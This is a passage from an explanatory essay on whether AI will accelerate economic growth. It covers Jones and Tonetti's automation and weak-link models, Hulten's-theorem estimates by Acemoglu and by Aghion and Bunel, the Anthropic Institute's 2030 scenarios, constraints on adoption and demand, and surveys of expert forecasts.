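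Computers seem to fit the pattern. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that computers' share of US business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though the number of transistors on a chip had grown 50-million-fold since the 1970s. Prices fell faster than use increased, as expected when σ is below 1.

We can't tell from this evidence how far below 1 σ is. In the model, a task's share of income changes with its relative price raised to the power 1−σ. Suppose computing became 100 times cheaper after 2000. If σ were 0.3 and computers kept doing the same tasks, their share would have fallen 25-fold, from 4.3% to about 0.2%. Their actual share fell by less than a third, so either computers took over many new tasks or σ is much closer to 1 than 0.3 is.

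Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, based mainly on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. One review of many studies found an average of 0.3, and two recent studies found values between 0.4 and 0.7. Those estimates include the effect of firms handing tasks over to machines, so σ between a fixed set of tasks should be lower.

### What perfect machines would add

Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Let M now stand for the output of all the tasks that machines perfect, and H for the output of the rest. Write e for (1−σ)/σ, which is above zero whenever σ is below 1. The production function is then

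Y^(−e) = a M^(−e) + b H^(−e)

where a and b reflect how important each group of tasks is. Dividing by Y^(−e) gives

1 = a (M/Y)^(−e) + b (H/Y)^(−e)

In a competitive market, where firms pay for each task according to what it adds to output, the two terms on the right are the groups' shares of total cost, s and 1−s. If M becomes infinite, the term a M^(−e) disappears from the first equation. The remaining term, b H^(−e), was equal to (1−s) Y^(−e) before the change, so

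new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Tasks that machines perfect | Share of costs (s) | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.005 times | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All cognitive work | 1/3 | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.38 times |
| Half of all work | 1/2 | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

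Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so if σ is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti assume that half of labour's two-thirds share of income goes to cognitive work, meaning tasks that someone could do remotely on a computer. Making all of that work infinitely productive would raise output by about 19% if σ is 0.3 (they round it down to 18%), 50% if σ is 0.5, and 238% if σ is 0.75. Conversable Economist reports a newer example from Jones in which replacing half of all inputs raises output by 19%, which implies a σ of 0.2.

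The formula leaves out two large effects. It assumes that the tasks on the list stay the same, but free software would soon do work that is outside the software industry today. It also holds the amount of remaining work fixed. If machines did all cognitive work, the people who used to do it could take other jobs. If everyone and everything freed in this way moved to the remaining tasks and was just as productive there, H would rise by a factor of 1/(1−s), and the exponent would become 1/(1−σ). The gain from perfecting cognitive work would then be 78% instead of 19% with σ at 0.3, and 125% instead of 50% with σ at 0.5. These figures are upper limits, because a lawyer can't become an electrician overnight, but the original figures are too low unless nobody changes jobs.

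### How much past growth came from automation

If perfecting a fixed set of tasks adds so little, sustained growth has to come from machines taking over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti tested this idea on US data. In their model, either a machine or a person can do any task, and a firm switches to the machine once it becomes cheaper. The gain comes after the switch, as the machine keeps improving much faster than the person would have. There is no gain at the moment of switching because the two cost the same.

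This leads to an equation for productivity growth:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline combines people's improvement at their tasks with every other source of TFP growth. TFP in private business grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate the baseline at about −0.1%, so almost all of the growth came from the second term, which is capital's share multiplied by how much faster machines improved than people. Capital's share averaged 0.35, and the gap in improvement was about 3.6 percentage points a year.

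They then imagine that machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. Capital's share of income actually rose to 42%, but in this scenario it would have fallen almost to zero, for the reason Baumol gave. Because the fast-improving part of the economy would have carried so little weight, at least 87% of TFP growth would have been lost. If no more tasks had been automated after 1987, the car industry would have lost 57% of its TFP growth, and retail and software about half of theirs.

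Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines had taken over. For each industry, the model listed at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimated what share of each task machines did in various years. The economists averaged these estimates. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

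ChatGPT's estimates are the least reliable part of the work. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. A language model can probably identify that machines now do most of the welding in car plants, but it has no good way to count what fraction of a manager's work machines did in 1957. When Jones and Tonetti halve the rate of automation that ChatGPT estimated, the estimated baseline rises from −0.1% to 1.1%, nearly all of TFP growth, and machines need to have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people. These figures are limits on the true values, so they don't show that automation was unimportant. But the claim that automation caused most of past growth depends on ChatGPT's estimates being roughly right.

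### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti use the same measurements to simulate the future. In the simulations, research produces ideas that improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. One simulation assumes that the pattern in private business since 1950 continues. The other assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as they did in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did.

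| | History continues | Whole economy resembles computing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start (2020) | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income compared with the old trend | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Singularity, more than 75 years away | Singularity before 2060 |
| If people always do some essential tasks | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year |

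The 0.5% in the last row is the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their own tasks, a figure they chose by judgement. If even 3% of tasks stay human forever, growth first rises and then falls to that rate, because machines end up producing almost unlimited amounts of everything else. This is an extreme case of Baumol's cost disease, with nearly all income going to the people who do the remaining tasks.

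In the first simulation, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether or not machines eventually do every task. People could therefore see growth rise slowly for decades without being able to tell which outcome was coming. Even without a singularity, growth could eventually approach 19% a year if the human share of tasks kept shrinking towards zero.

The second simulation is useful mainly as evidence that weak links can slow an explosion without preventing it. Even when every machine improves at the pace of the computer industry, the model takes about 40 years to reach a singularity. Its dates are not forecasts, because it starts in 2020 with growth at twice the trend, which the United States did not have.

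All these figures come from the March 2026 version of the paper, which is marked preliminary. They have changed with each revision. In the January version, income in 2060 was 19% above trend if history continued, compared with 13% in March. By May, Jones was showing slides in which growth in the fast simulation reached 13% in 2040, up from 9.6%. Jones and Tonetti released another version in November.

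Jones's view lies between the two simulations. He expects growth to accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He thinks growth could then exceed 5% a year, according to *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his journal article. According to an author's note, he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, and the company first approached him after he had finished the article.

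### How fast automation would have to be

The model also shows how quickly machines would have to take over tasks to outrun the bottlenecks. Let x be the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. As people concentrate on fewer tasks, they can do more of each. If machines also improve fast enough to keep capital's share of income steady, then

growth of output per worker = baseline + x / (1−σ)

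With the historical values, this is −0.1 + 1.7/0.7, or about 2.3% a year, close to the trend. The table shows the x required for faster growth if the baseline is zero.

| Growth of output per worker | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 4% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 2% |
| 10% a year | 8% | 7% | 5% | 4% |
| 30% a year | 24% | 21% | 15% | 12% |

If σ is 0.3, growth of 10% a year would require machines to take over human tasks about four times as fast as in the past. The computer industry's average rate since 1987, 4.2% a year, would be enough only if σ were near 0.6. A constant x produces constant growth, so superexponential growth requires x to keep rising. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also extended their three-sector research model to derive a speed of automation that overcomes bottlenecks.

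### Whether σ settles the argument

Nobody knows σ precisely. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 as their main value in a talk in early January 2026, then lowered it to 0.3 by March and 0.2 by the summer. In their slow simulation, these differences could determine whether a singularity occurs. A singularity requires a loop gain above 1, and their approximate formula gives a gain of about 0.9 when σ is 0.2 and about 1.3 when σ is 0.5.

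All the estimates also come from economies in which machines were improving at ordinary rates, so they can't rule out two possibilities. If machine work became much cheaper, firms might reorganise to need less of the scarce human work, which would make σ higher in the long run than past data suggest. People might also refuse substitutes for some things, such as human teachers for their children, at any price.

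Epoch AI calls Baumol effects "overrated" on the basis of its GATE model. The model includes bottlenecks, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of about 0.6, but growth usually still accelerated a lot even when the bottlenecks were much stronger.

Growth can be explosive for a time even when a bottleneck keeps the eventual gain finite, provided that the gain is large and arrives quickly. Suppose that within five years machines became perfect at tasks that make up 30% of total costs. By a rough calculation with the formula for perfect machines, if σ is 0.6 and all the freed workers and capital move to other tasks, output rises about 2.4-fold, or nearly 20% a year for five years. If σ is 0.3 and none of them move, output rises by only 17%, or about 3% a year. In both cases the boost ends after five years unless machines take over more tasks.

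GATE's fast growth is therefore consistent with the theory of weak links, but it shows that weak links restrict growth much less when automation is rapid and workers can change jobs. Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE doesn't explicitly model the robotics needed for manual work or how technologies spread through the economy. Both omissions make rapid automation look easier than it is.

### Whether the past rate of automation still applies

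Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts Jones and Tonetti's account of past growth but doubts that it describes a future with advanced AI. In their simulations, new ideas improve machines at every task in fixed proportions. Coey expects companies to direct research at the bottlenecks, where it would be most profitable. He also objects that the simulations treat all ideas alike, so AI can't improve itself faster than it improves everything else. And in the model, each task is done entirely by a machine or a person, but many people use AI to get more done themselves. If AI makes nurses and electricians more productive, human tasks could improve by more than 0.5% a year without anyone automating them.

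The last objection seems the strongest, because the 0.5% rate is an assumption and determines how low growth can fall. Directed research is less certain to help. Scarce, expensive work has always attracted inventors, but costs in education and construction have stayed high. That incentive will matter more if AI makes such problems easier to solve. Coey gives reasons to expect this but no estimate, and he admits that suggesting extensions to a model is much easier than building them.

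Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, has a disagreement with Jones that is almost entirely about timing. He expects general-purpose robots to match a typical worker by about 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. He argues that once people are no longer the weak link, the elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks stops mattering, though energy and similar limits would remain. He believes that Jones and Tonetti's model would produce growth like his forecast under his assumptions.

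McCluskey points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so the data largely miss AI systems that can learn many kinds of task. Jones and Tonetti expect some work to stay human for several decades, such as calming a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten. McCluskey expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. He adds that care and sport might stay human, but that companies can build more factories without either.

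If weak links remain only in consumer services, robots and factories could still multiply quickly. But with σ below 1, spending would shift towards the scarce human services, so GDP would grow more slowly than physical output. Weak links in mining, construction or chip manufacturing would slow the growth of both.

The two sides therefore differ mainly over how fast machines will take over the tasks that people still do. Raising σ from 0.2 to 0.6 only halves the automation rate needed for any given growth, while forecasts of that rate differ far more. Jones and Tonetti's historical figure is 1.7% a year. If machines cut the share of tasks people do from 19% to 1% in four years, in line with McCluskey's expectations, the rate would be above 50% a year.

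Growth stayed near 2% a year, and even slowed slightly after 2000, while computers became widespread, which is a strong argument for expecting the historical rate to continue. The last few tasks in a job can also take a very long time to automate. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which completed a desert race for the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005 but have still replaced few drivers more than twenty years later.

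Recent progress in computer work suggests the opposite. The failure rate of OpenAI's agents on short research tasks fell from 77% to 54% between March and October 2026. If each success meant that AI had taken over a task from people, the tasks left to people would be shrinking by more than 40% a year, though completing a task falls far short of reorganising a company's work.

Automation of physical work is much further behind. Even the top of Denain and Rivière's range, 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, is tiny beside a world workforce of billions. People would still do most manual tasks in the early 2030s even if McCluskey's date for capable robots is right.

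AI may therefore take over cognitive work quickly while physical work holds the economy back. If machines perfected all cognitive work over ten years, output would rise by 19% to 78% with σ at 0.3, depending on how easily people could move to other jobs. That would add roughly 2 to 6 percentage points to annual growth over the decade, or 4 to 8 points with σ at 0.5. These figures leave out whatever the AI invents meanwhile, including better robots, which could remove the next weak link sooner.

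## Estimates for the next ten years, and what delays the gains

Most estimates for the next ten years come from a simpler calculation than the growth models described so far. Economists estimate how much cheaper AI will make each kind of work, then weight the savings by how much the economy spends on that work. The estimate depends on four inputs, and small disagreements about each one multiply into very large differences in estimated growth.

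### One formula, two answers

If a task accounts for 1% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.1% more with the same workers and machines. Economists call this rule Hulten's theorem. Applied to AI, it becomes

TFP gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those that firms hand to AI × cost saving × labour's weight in output

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu used this formula to forecast ten years of gains, and so did Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs.

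| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of value added in those tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | about 10 |

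The tenfold gap comes from more than one input. The largest disagreement, over how much work AI can affect, accounts for only a factor of three. Acemoglu expects AI to take over about 5% of the work, while Aghion and Bunel expect 30% (the first two rows multiplied together).

Acemoglu's low inputs come from his distinction between easy and hard tasks, as Shenk summarises it. An easy task, such as transcribing audio, has an objective measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Hard tasks, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class of teenagers, have neither. Acemoglu argues that without a clear measure of success, AI can only imitate the average person. Korinek replies that tasks range continuously from easy to hard, and that AI will keep getting better at harder ones as developers train larger models.

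The formula gives a level effect, so the yearly figures in the table would not continue after the ten years. It also leaves out new discoveries and the extra capital that firms buy when productivity rises, and it becomes less accurate as the savings get larger.

### Which inputs events have overtaken

Acemoglu's estimate that AI can affect 20% of work now looks the least accurate of his estimates. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI already affected 14% of tasks, weighted by wages, in mid-2026. They base this on work-related use of Anthropic's model Claude in late 2025. The figure is conservative because it counts tasks that AI only assists with at half weight and leaves out tasks where people rarely use AI. In their scenarios, the share reaches 20% to 50% by 2030, so Acemoglu's estimate is now at the bottom of the range.

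Acemoglu's other inputs have held up better. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, but only for a few tasks and only some of the time. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that in mid-2026 people used AI about 10% of the time on tasks it could affect, still well below Acemoglu's 23%. Field trials and evidence from leading firms suggest cost savings of about 26% to 36%, so his 27% is reasonable for ordinary use today. It may be too low for a ten-year forecast, since AI systems now complete more work unaided.

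With these mid-2026 figures and a labour weight of 60%, the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.2% to 0.3% so far. That is a third to almost half of the gain Acemoglu forecast for ten years, after about a quarter of the time. His forecast therefore looks too low, but raising the share of affected tasks from 20% to 50% and keeping his other inputs gives 1.7% over ten years, which is still below Aghion and Bunel's forecast.

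### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory published the most detailed recent model through the Anthropic Institute in September 2026. Anthropic sells AI and benefits if people expect AI to transform the economy. The paper includes a note that its views are not necessarily the company's, and readers can change the model's inputs in an online tool. Conversable Economist reports that Jones expects AI to add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

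The model divides workers into two groups, and AI affects the tasks of only one, the 62% who work in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work). AI either helps a worker with a task or does the task alone. When it does a task alone, the wages for that task go to the owners of capital instead, and displaced workers have to look for other jobs. The table gives the main inputs for 2030.

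| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks performed with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 that AI automates | 50 | 25 | 0 |

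These are assumptions, chosen to span the range of published views. They lead to the following results at the start of 2030.

| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP above the no-AI path | 0 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
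| Wage in cognitive occupations | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

GDP rises by much more than TFP because firms need more capital for the work that AI takes over. In the substantial scenario, TFP is about 3% higher and the capital stock is 14% larger. Capital earns about 40% of income, so the extra capital adds more than 5% to output.

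The results therefore depend heavily on how easily firms can obtain capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the return on capital. If it grew by only 1%, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21% higher than without AI, instead of 32%, and the average wage would be 9% lower than without AI. If firms could obtain unlimited capital at today's return, GDP would be 43% higher than without AI and the average wage 30% higher.

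Unemployment depends on another uncertain assumption, how fast cognitive workers' wages fall. In the model, wages move halfway each year toward the level that would keep everyone employed. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted at once, cognitive workers' pay would end up 42% below the no-AI path, but their unemployment rate would be only 2.6%. If wages hardly moved, their unemployment rate would reach 24%. GDP would vary much less, from 37% above the no-AI path in the first case to 29% above it in the second.

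The large wage gains outside cognitive work also depend on the model leaving out robots. Without robots, physical work becomes scarce and expensive as AI makes cognitive work cheap. Capable robots would raise output further but could eliminate those wage gains.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and how much time it will save. When they ran each person's answers through the model, the median result was GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path, close to the substantial scenario. Opinions varied widely, and about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time at all, even on tasks that suit it.

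### Why faster research adds under 1% by 2030

Even in the extreme scenario, faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. The model assumes that research takes the same share of GDP with or without AI, 3.5% in 2024 and 4.1% in 2030, so AI raises research effort only by as much as it raises GDP, at most 32%. Extra research makes ideas grow faster, but it takes years for faster growth to change the stock much. In the extreme scenario, ideas grow by 2.02% in the final year, compared with 1.67% a year without AI.

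Waiting longer wouldn't help much, because ideas get harder to find. Korinek and colleagues use returns to research of 0.35, based on Bloom and colleagues' estimates. At that value, if research effort stayed 32% higher forever, the stock of ideas would end up about 10% larger after several decades.

The assumption of a single, low return for all research matters. The three-sector model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues uses returns of about 1 for software and 5 for hardware, the two fields where improvements feed back most directly into AI. In the Anthropic Institute's model, new ideas never make AI better at automating tasks. Any such improvement has to be assumed in the inputs, as in the extreme scenario, where AI's productivity gain per task more than doubles by 2030. The model can't produce a singularity, and Korinek and colleagues say its research effects are probably a lower bound.

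This limitation matters less over four years than it would over twenty. The paper stops at 2030, largely because it leaves out robotics. It also omits catastrophes, political reactions, recessions and financial crises, any of which could outweigh the effects it includes.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas, who have bet money against growth of 15%, accept that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth. They show that a textbook model can produce it with innocuous-looking numbers once machines replace workers. But they argue that five assumptions would all have to hold:

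1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things machines produce.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, so technology itself grows explosively.

### How fast firms adopt AI

The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy within ten years. Shenk notes that electrification took about 40 years and computerisation about 20. In the extreme scenario, use of AI on the tasks it can affect rises from 10% to 60% in three and a half years. If use reached only 20% and the rest of the scenario stayed the same, the formula would give a TFP gain of about 5% instead of 14%.

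Rules cause some of the delay. AI reads medical images more accurately than most radiologists, according to Shenk, but a hospital that wants to use it must deal with medical device regulation, insurance codes and the question of who pays when the software misses a tumour. Organisations also have to change how they work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) argues that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on this kind of change than on what AI can do.

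In the formula, better AI raises the share of tasks it can affect and the saving on each, while the need for organisational change limits how often firms use it. These inputs multiply, so slow adoption holds back the gain however capable AI becomes. Boris Vujcic, vice-president of the European Central Bank, also treats adoption as decisive. He said that rapid adoption could add up to 0.4 percentage points a year to euro-area productivity growth over ten years, according to Business AM's *Snellere invoering van AI kan productiviteit in de eurozone fors verhogen* (2026).

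One reply is that AI could speed up its own adoption by doing the compliance work and software integration that slowed earlier technologies. This seems plausible for paperwork, but less so for decisions that regulators, courts or professional boards insist on making themselves. Another reply is that adoption doesn't have to be complete. Using the GATE model, Epoch AI found that growth could exceed 20% with only 30% of tasks automated. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, AI takes part in 30% of tasks, but growth reaches only 15%. Neither model explains why firms would reorganise that quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including slow automation and regulation, and found neither of these two decisive, but they asked about growth by 2100, which leaves much more time for adoption.

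### Who buys the output and who pays for the machines

The second assumption fails if people spend their extra income on things that machines don't make. Weak links can cause this by making human work expensive, but tastes can have the same effect. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts that once machines meet people's basic needs cheaply, a growing share of spending will go to what he calls the relational sector, where part of a good's value is that a particular human provided it. He compares this with the shift that moved 40% of American workers from farms to factories and offices.

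GDP growth is roughly the average of each sector's growth, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose that automated production grows by 30% a year and everything else by 1%. If people spend half their income on automated goods, the economy grows by 15.5%. If that share falls to 10%, the economy grows by only 3.9%, even though automated production is still growing by 30%.

The farm comparison shows that spending can shift on this scale, but that shift took generations. The extreme scenario assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so spending already shifts towards human work, and growth still reaches 15% in 2030. A change in tastes could therefore easily end double-digit growth after a few years, but it would have to be fast to prevent it altogether.

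The third assumption is that consumers and firms will spend enough to buy the extra output. Workers as a group gain almost nothing in the extreme scenario, so the buyers would have to be the owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher, or firms that want the output for investment. The Anthropic Institute's model can't show what happens if these two groups don't spend enough, because it leaves out the feedback in which layoffs reduce spending and cause more layoffs.

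AI investment is now supporting demand. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, said in October 2026 that AI spending was keeping world growth near 3% (Stan, 2026, *IMF says AI investment is keeping global growth near 3%*). Asian hardware makers were gaining most. This spending is evidence against the worry that nobody will invest, but building data centres raises GDP whether or not the centres later make anyone more productive.

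The investment needed for double-digit growth would be far larger. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56% above the no-AI path. The model's capital stock is worth about 3.5 years of output, and GDP without AI would be about $33.5 trillion, so the difference is roughly $65 trillion. Most of that capital would have to be added in 2028 and 2029, when US output would total perhaps $80 trillion. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would fund. They justify this by noting that investors around the world finance computing capacity, which takes only a year or two to build. Even so, investment on this scale seems very unlikely by 2030, which makes the scenario's growth rate hard to believe.

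### Cyberattacks and automated research

Cyberattacks would reduce growth in much the same way as machines wearing out faster. If attacks on a fully automated economy destroyed another 5% of capital every year, growth would be five percentage points lower. With capital worth 3.5 years of output, the losses would equal about 17% of GDP a year, far more than ordinary cybercrime could plausibly cause. Attacks might slow growth more by making firms reluctant to give AI access to important systems, which would delay adoption, than by destroying capital.

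One objection to the last assumption, explosive progress in technology, is that research has contributed less to growth than people tend to think. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites a US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that privately financed research adds only about 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth. If AI made that contribution ten times as large, TFP growth would rise by 1.8 points. With the multiplier of 1.5 from the first section, growth in output per worker would eventually rise by 2.7 points, to just under 5% a year. The estimate leaves out publicly funded research, and AI research might improve the researchers themselves, which past research did not do.

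Epoch AI uses this figure to argue that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work. If so, double-digit growth might not depend on the fifth assumption, since the fully automated economy in Erdil and Besiroglu's model can grow by 30% a year without it. But machines can't yet do most physical work, so full automation within ten years would still require a lot of research, particularly on robots.

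## Expert forecasts, market prices and the growth figures so far

The growth models turn assumptions about AI into growth rates, but they don't measure how likely the assumptions are. Surveys, bond prices and bets give some evidence of what people expect. Official statistics now run to the third quarter of 2026, late enough to show early effects if there are any.

### What economists and AI experts expect

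Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026: economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and the general public. The survey took about eight hours to complete. The table gives each group's median forecast for average yearly GDP growth, with company staff and policy researchers combined as AI experts.

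| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

These are rates for total GDP, so growth per person would be lower by the rate of population growth. The 2.5% figure is higher than most forecasts by government agencies and banks, which are about 2% for 2025–2029.

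In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Economists gave this a 14% chance on average. They gave 47% to a moderate scenario, in which AI can do almost any five-day freelance programming job, and 39% to a slow one.

Growth of 3.5% is surprisingly low for a world with such capable machines. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula, with σ at 0.3, output per worker would grow that fast if machines took over about 2.5% of the remaining human tasks each year, compared with 1.7% in the past. So economists seem to expect AI that can do most work to take over tasks only about one and a half times as fast as earlier machines did.

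*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, lists the economists' reasons. Many pointed to the decades that passed before electricity and computers raised productivity. Others mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of chips and power. The economists' other answers are consistent with slow adoption. In the rapid scenario, they expect workers to use generative AI for 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050.

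The median also leaves out a lot of uncertainty. For 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario, the median economist gives a 10% chance that growth will be below 1% and a 10% chance that it will be above 7%.

The survey's sample and design may have affected its results. Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed it, and just two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have kept forecasts close to those rates. The earlier survey about growth up to 2100 had the same weakness.

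### What the forecasters disagree about

Cunningham concluded from his compendium of forecasts that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics". In his view, forecasters differ much more over how fast AI will improve than over how fast firms will adopt it or how well it can replace human work. Karger and colleagues split up the variance of economists' forecasts, a measure of their spread, and reached the opposite conclusion.

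The method starts from a standard identity:

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

The first term is the spread that remains once the pace of AI progress is known, and the second is the spread that comes from not knowing it. Each term has two parts, individual economists' uncertainty and disagreement between economists. For GDP growth in 2025–2029, the shares are as follows.

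| Source of the spread | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, given the pace of AI progress | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| The pace of AI progress | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's economic effects therefore contributes about 50 times as much as disagreement about its pace. An economist at the 25th percentile gives rapid progress a 7% chance, and one at the 75th gives it 20%. If both expect growth of 3.3% with rapid progress and 2.3% without it, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 percentage points. But the middle half of economists' growth forecasts for the rapid scenario runs from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

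This calculation also shows why Cunningham could be right about a different group. If two forecasters both expected rapid progress to bring 20% growth, the same difference in probability would separate their overall forecasts by 2.4 points. Disagreement about the pace of AI matters only among people who think capable AI would raise growth a lot, and few of the surveyed economists do. Cunningham was comparing economists with AI insiders, some of whom predict growth of 10% to 30%. Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may not include the most extreme views.

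The scenarios are also broad, so two people who both imagine rapid progress may be picturing AI systems with different abilities, and the resulting difference in their forecasts is counted as a disagreement about economics. Written answers suggest that this was a minor problem, since most people who departed from the scenarios made the same change, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

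On balance, the survey supports Karger and colleagues' reading. When asked to assume the same rapid progress in AI, AI experts forecast growth of 5.3% by mid-century and economists forecast 3.5%. Neither figure is close to what some AI company leaders predict, so the disagreement would probably persist even if everyone agreed about the technology. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two sides start from different beliefs about how the world changes, and still disagree widely when they have an incentive to agree.

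### Whether errors about AI carry over to growth

Forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of them against what happened. Superforecasters and the public did worst, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. In a 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

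Forecasts over shorter periods were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025; the actual score was 40.7%. The median was also fairly close on most other tests, but it was 20 points too low on one cybersecurity test.

These errors suggest that economists gave too little weight to rapid progress, but correcting them would change their growth forecasts only slightly. An economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise their forecast from 2.5% to about 3.3%. A separate panel in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the economists in this survey did, yet its economic forecasts were about the same.

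Todd and most other forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP by now. But AI improved faster than they expected, so a given improvement has, if anything, had less effect on growth so far than they assumed. This doesn't tell us much about the next decade, because almost everyone expected the effect to come later.

Errors about adoption and revenue are more relevant to growth. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. That revenue equals only about a third of one per cent of US GDP, and much of it comes from customers abroad, so even a large error in forecasting it would have been hard to notice in GDP.

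### Why interest rates should rise before growth does

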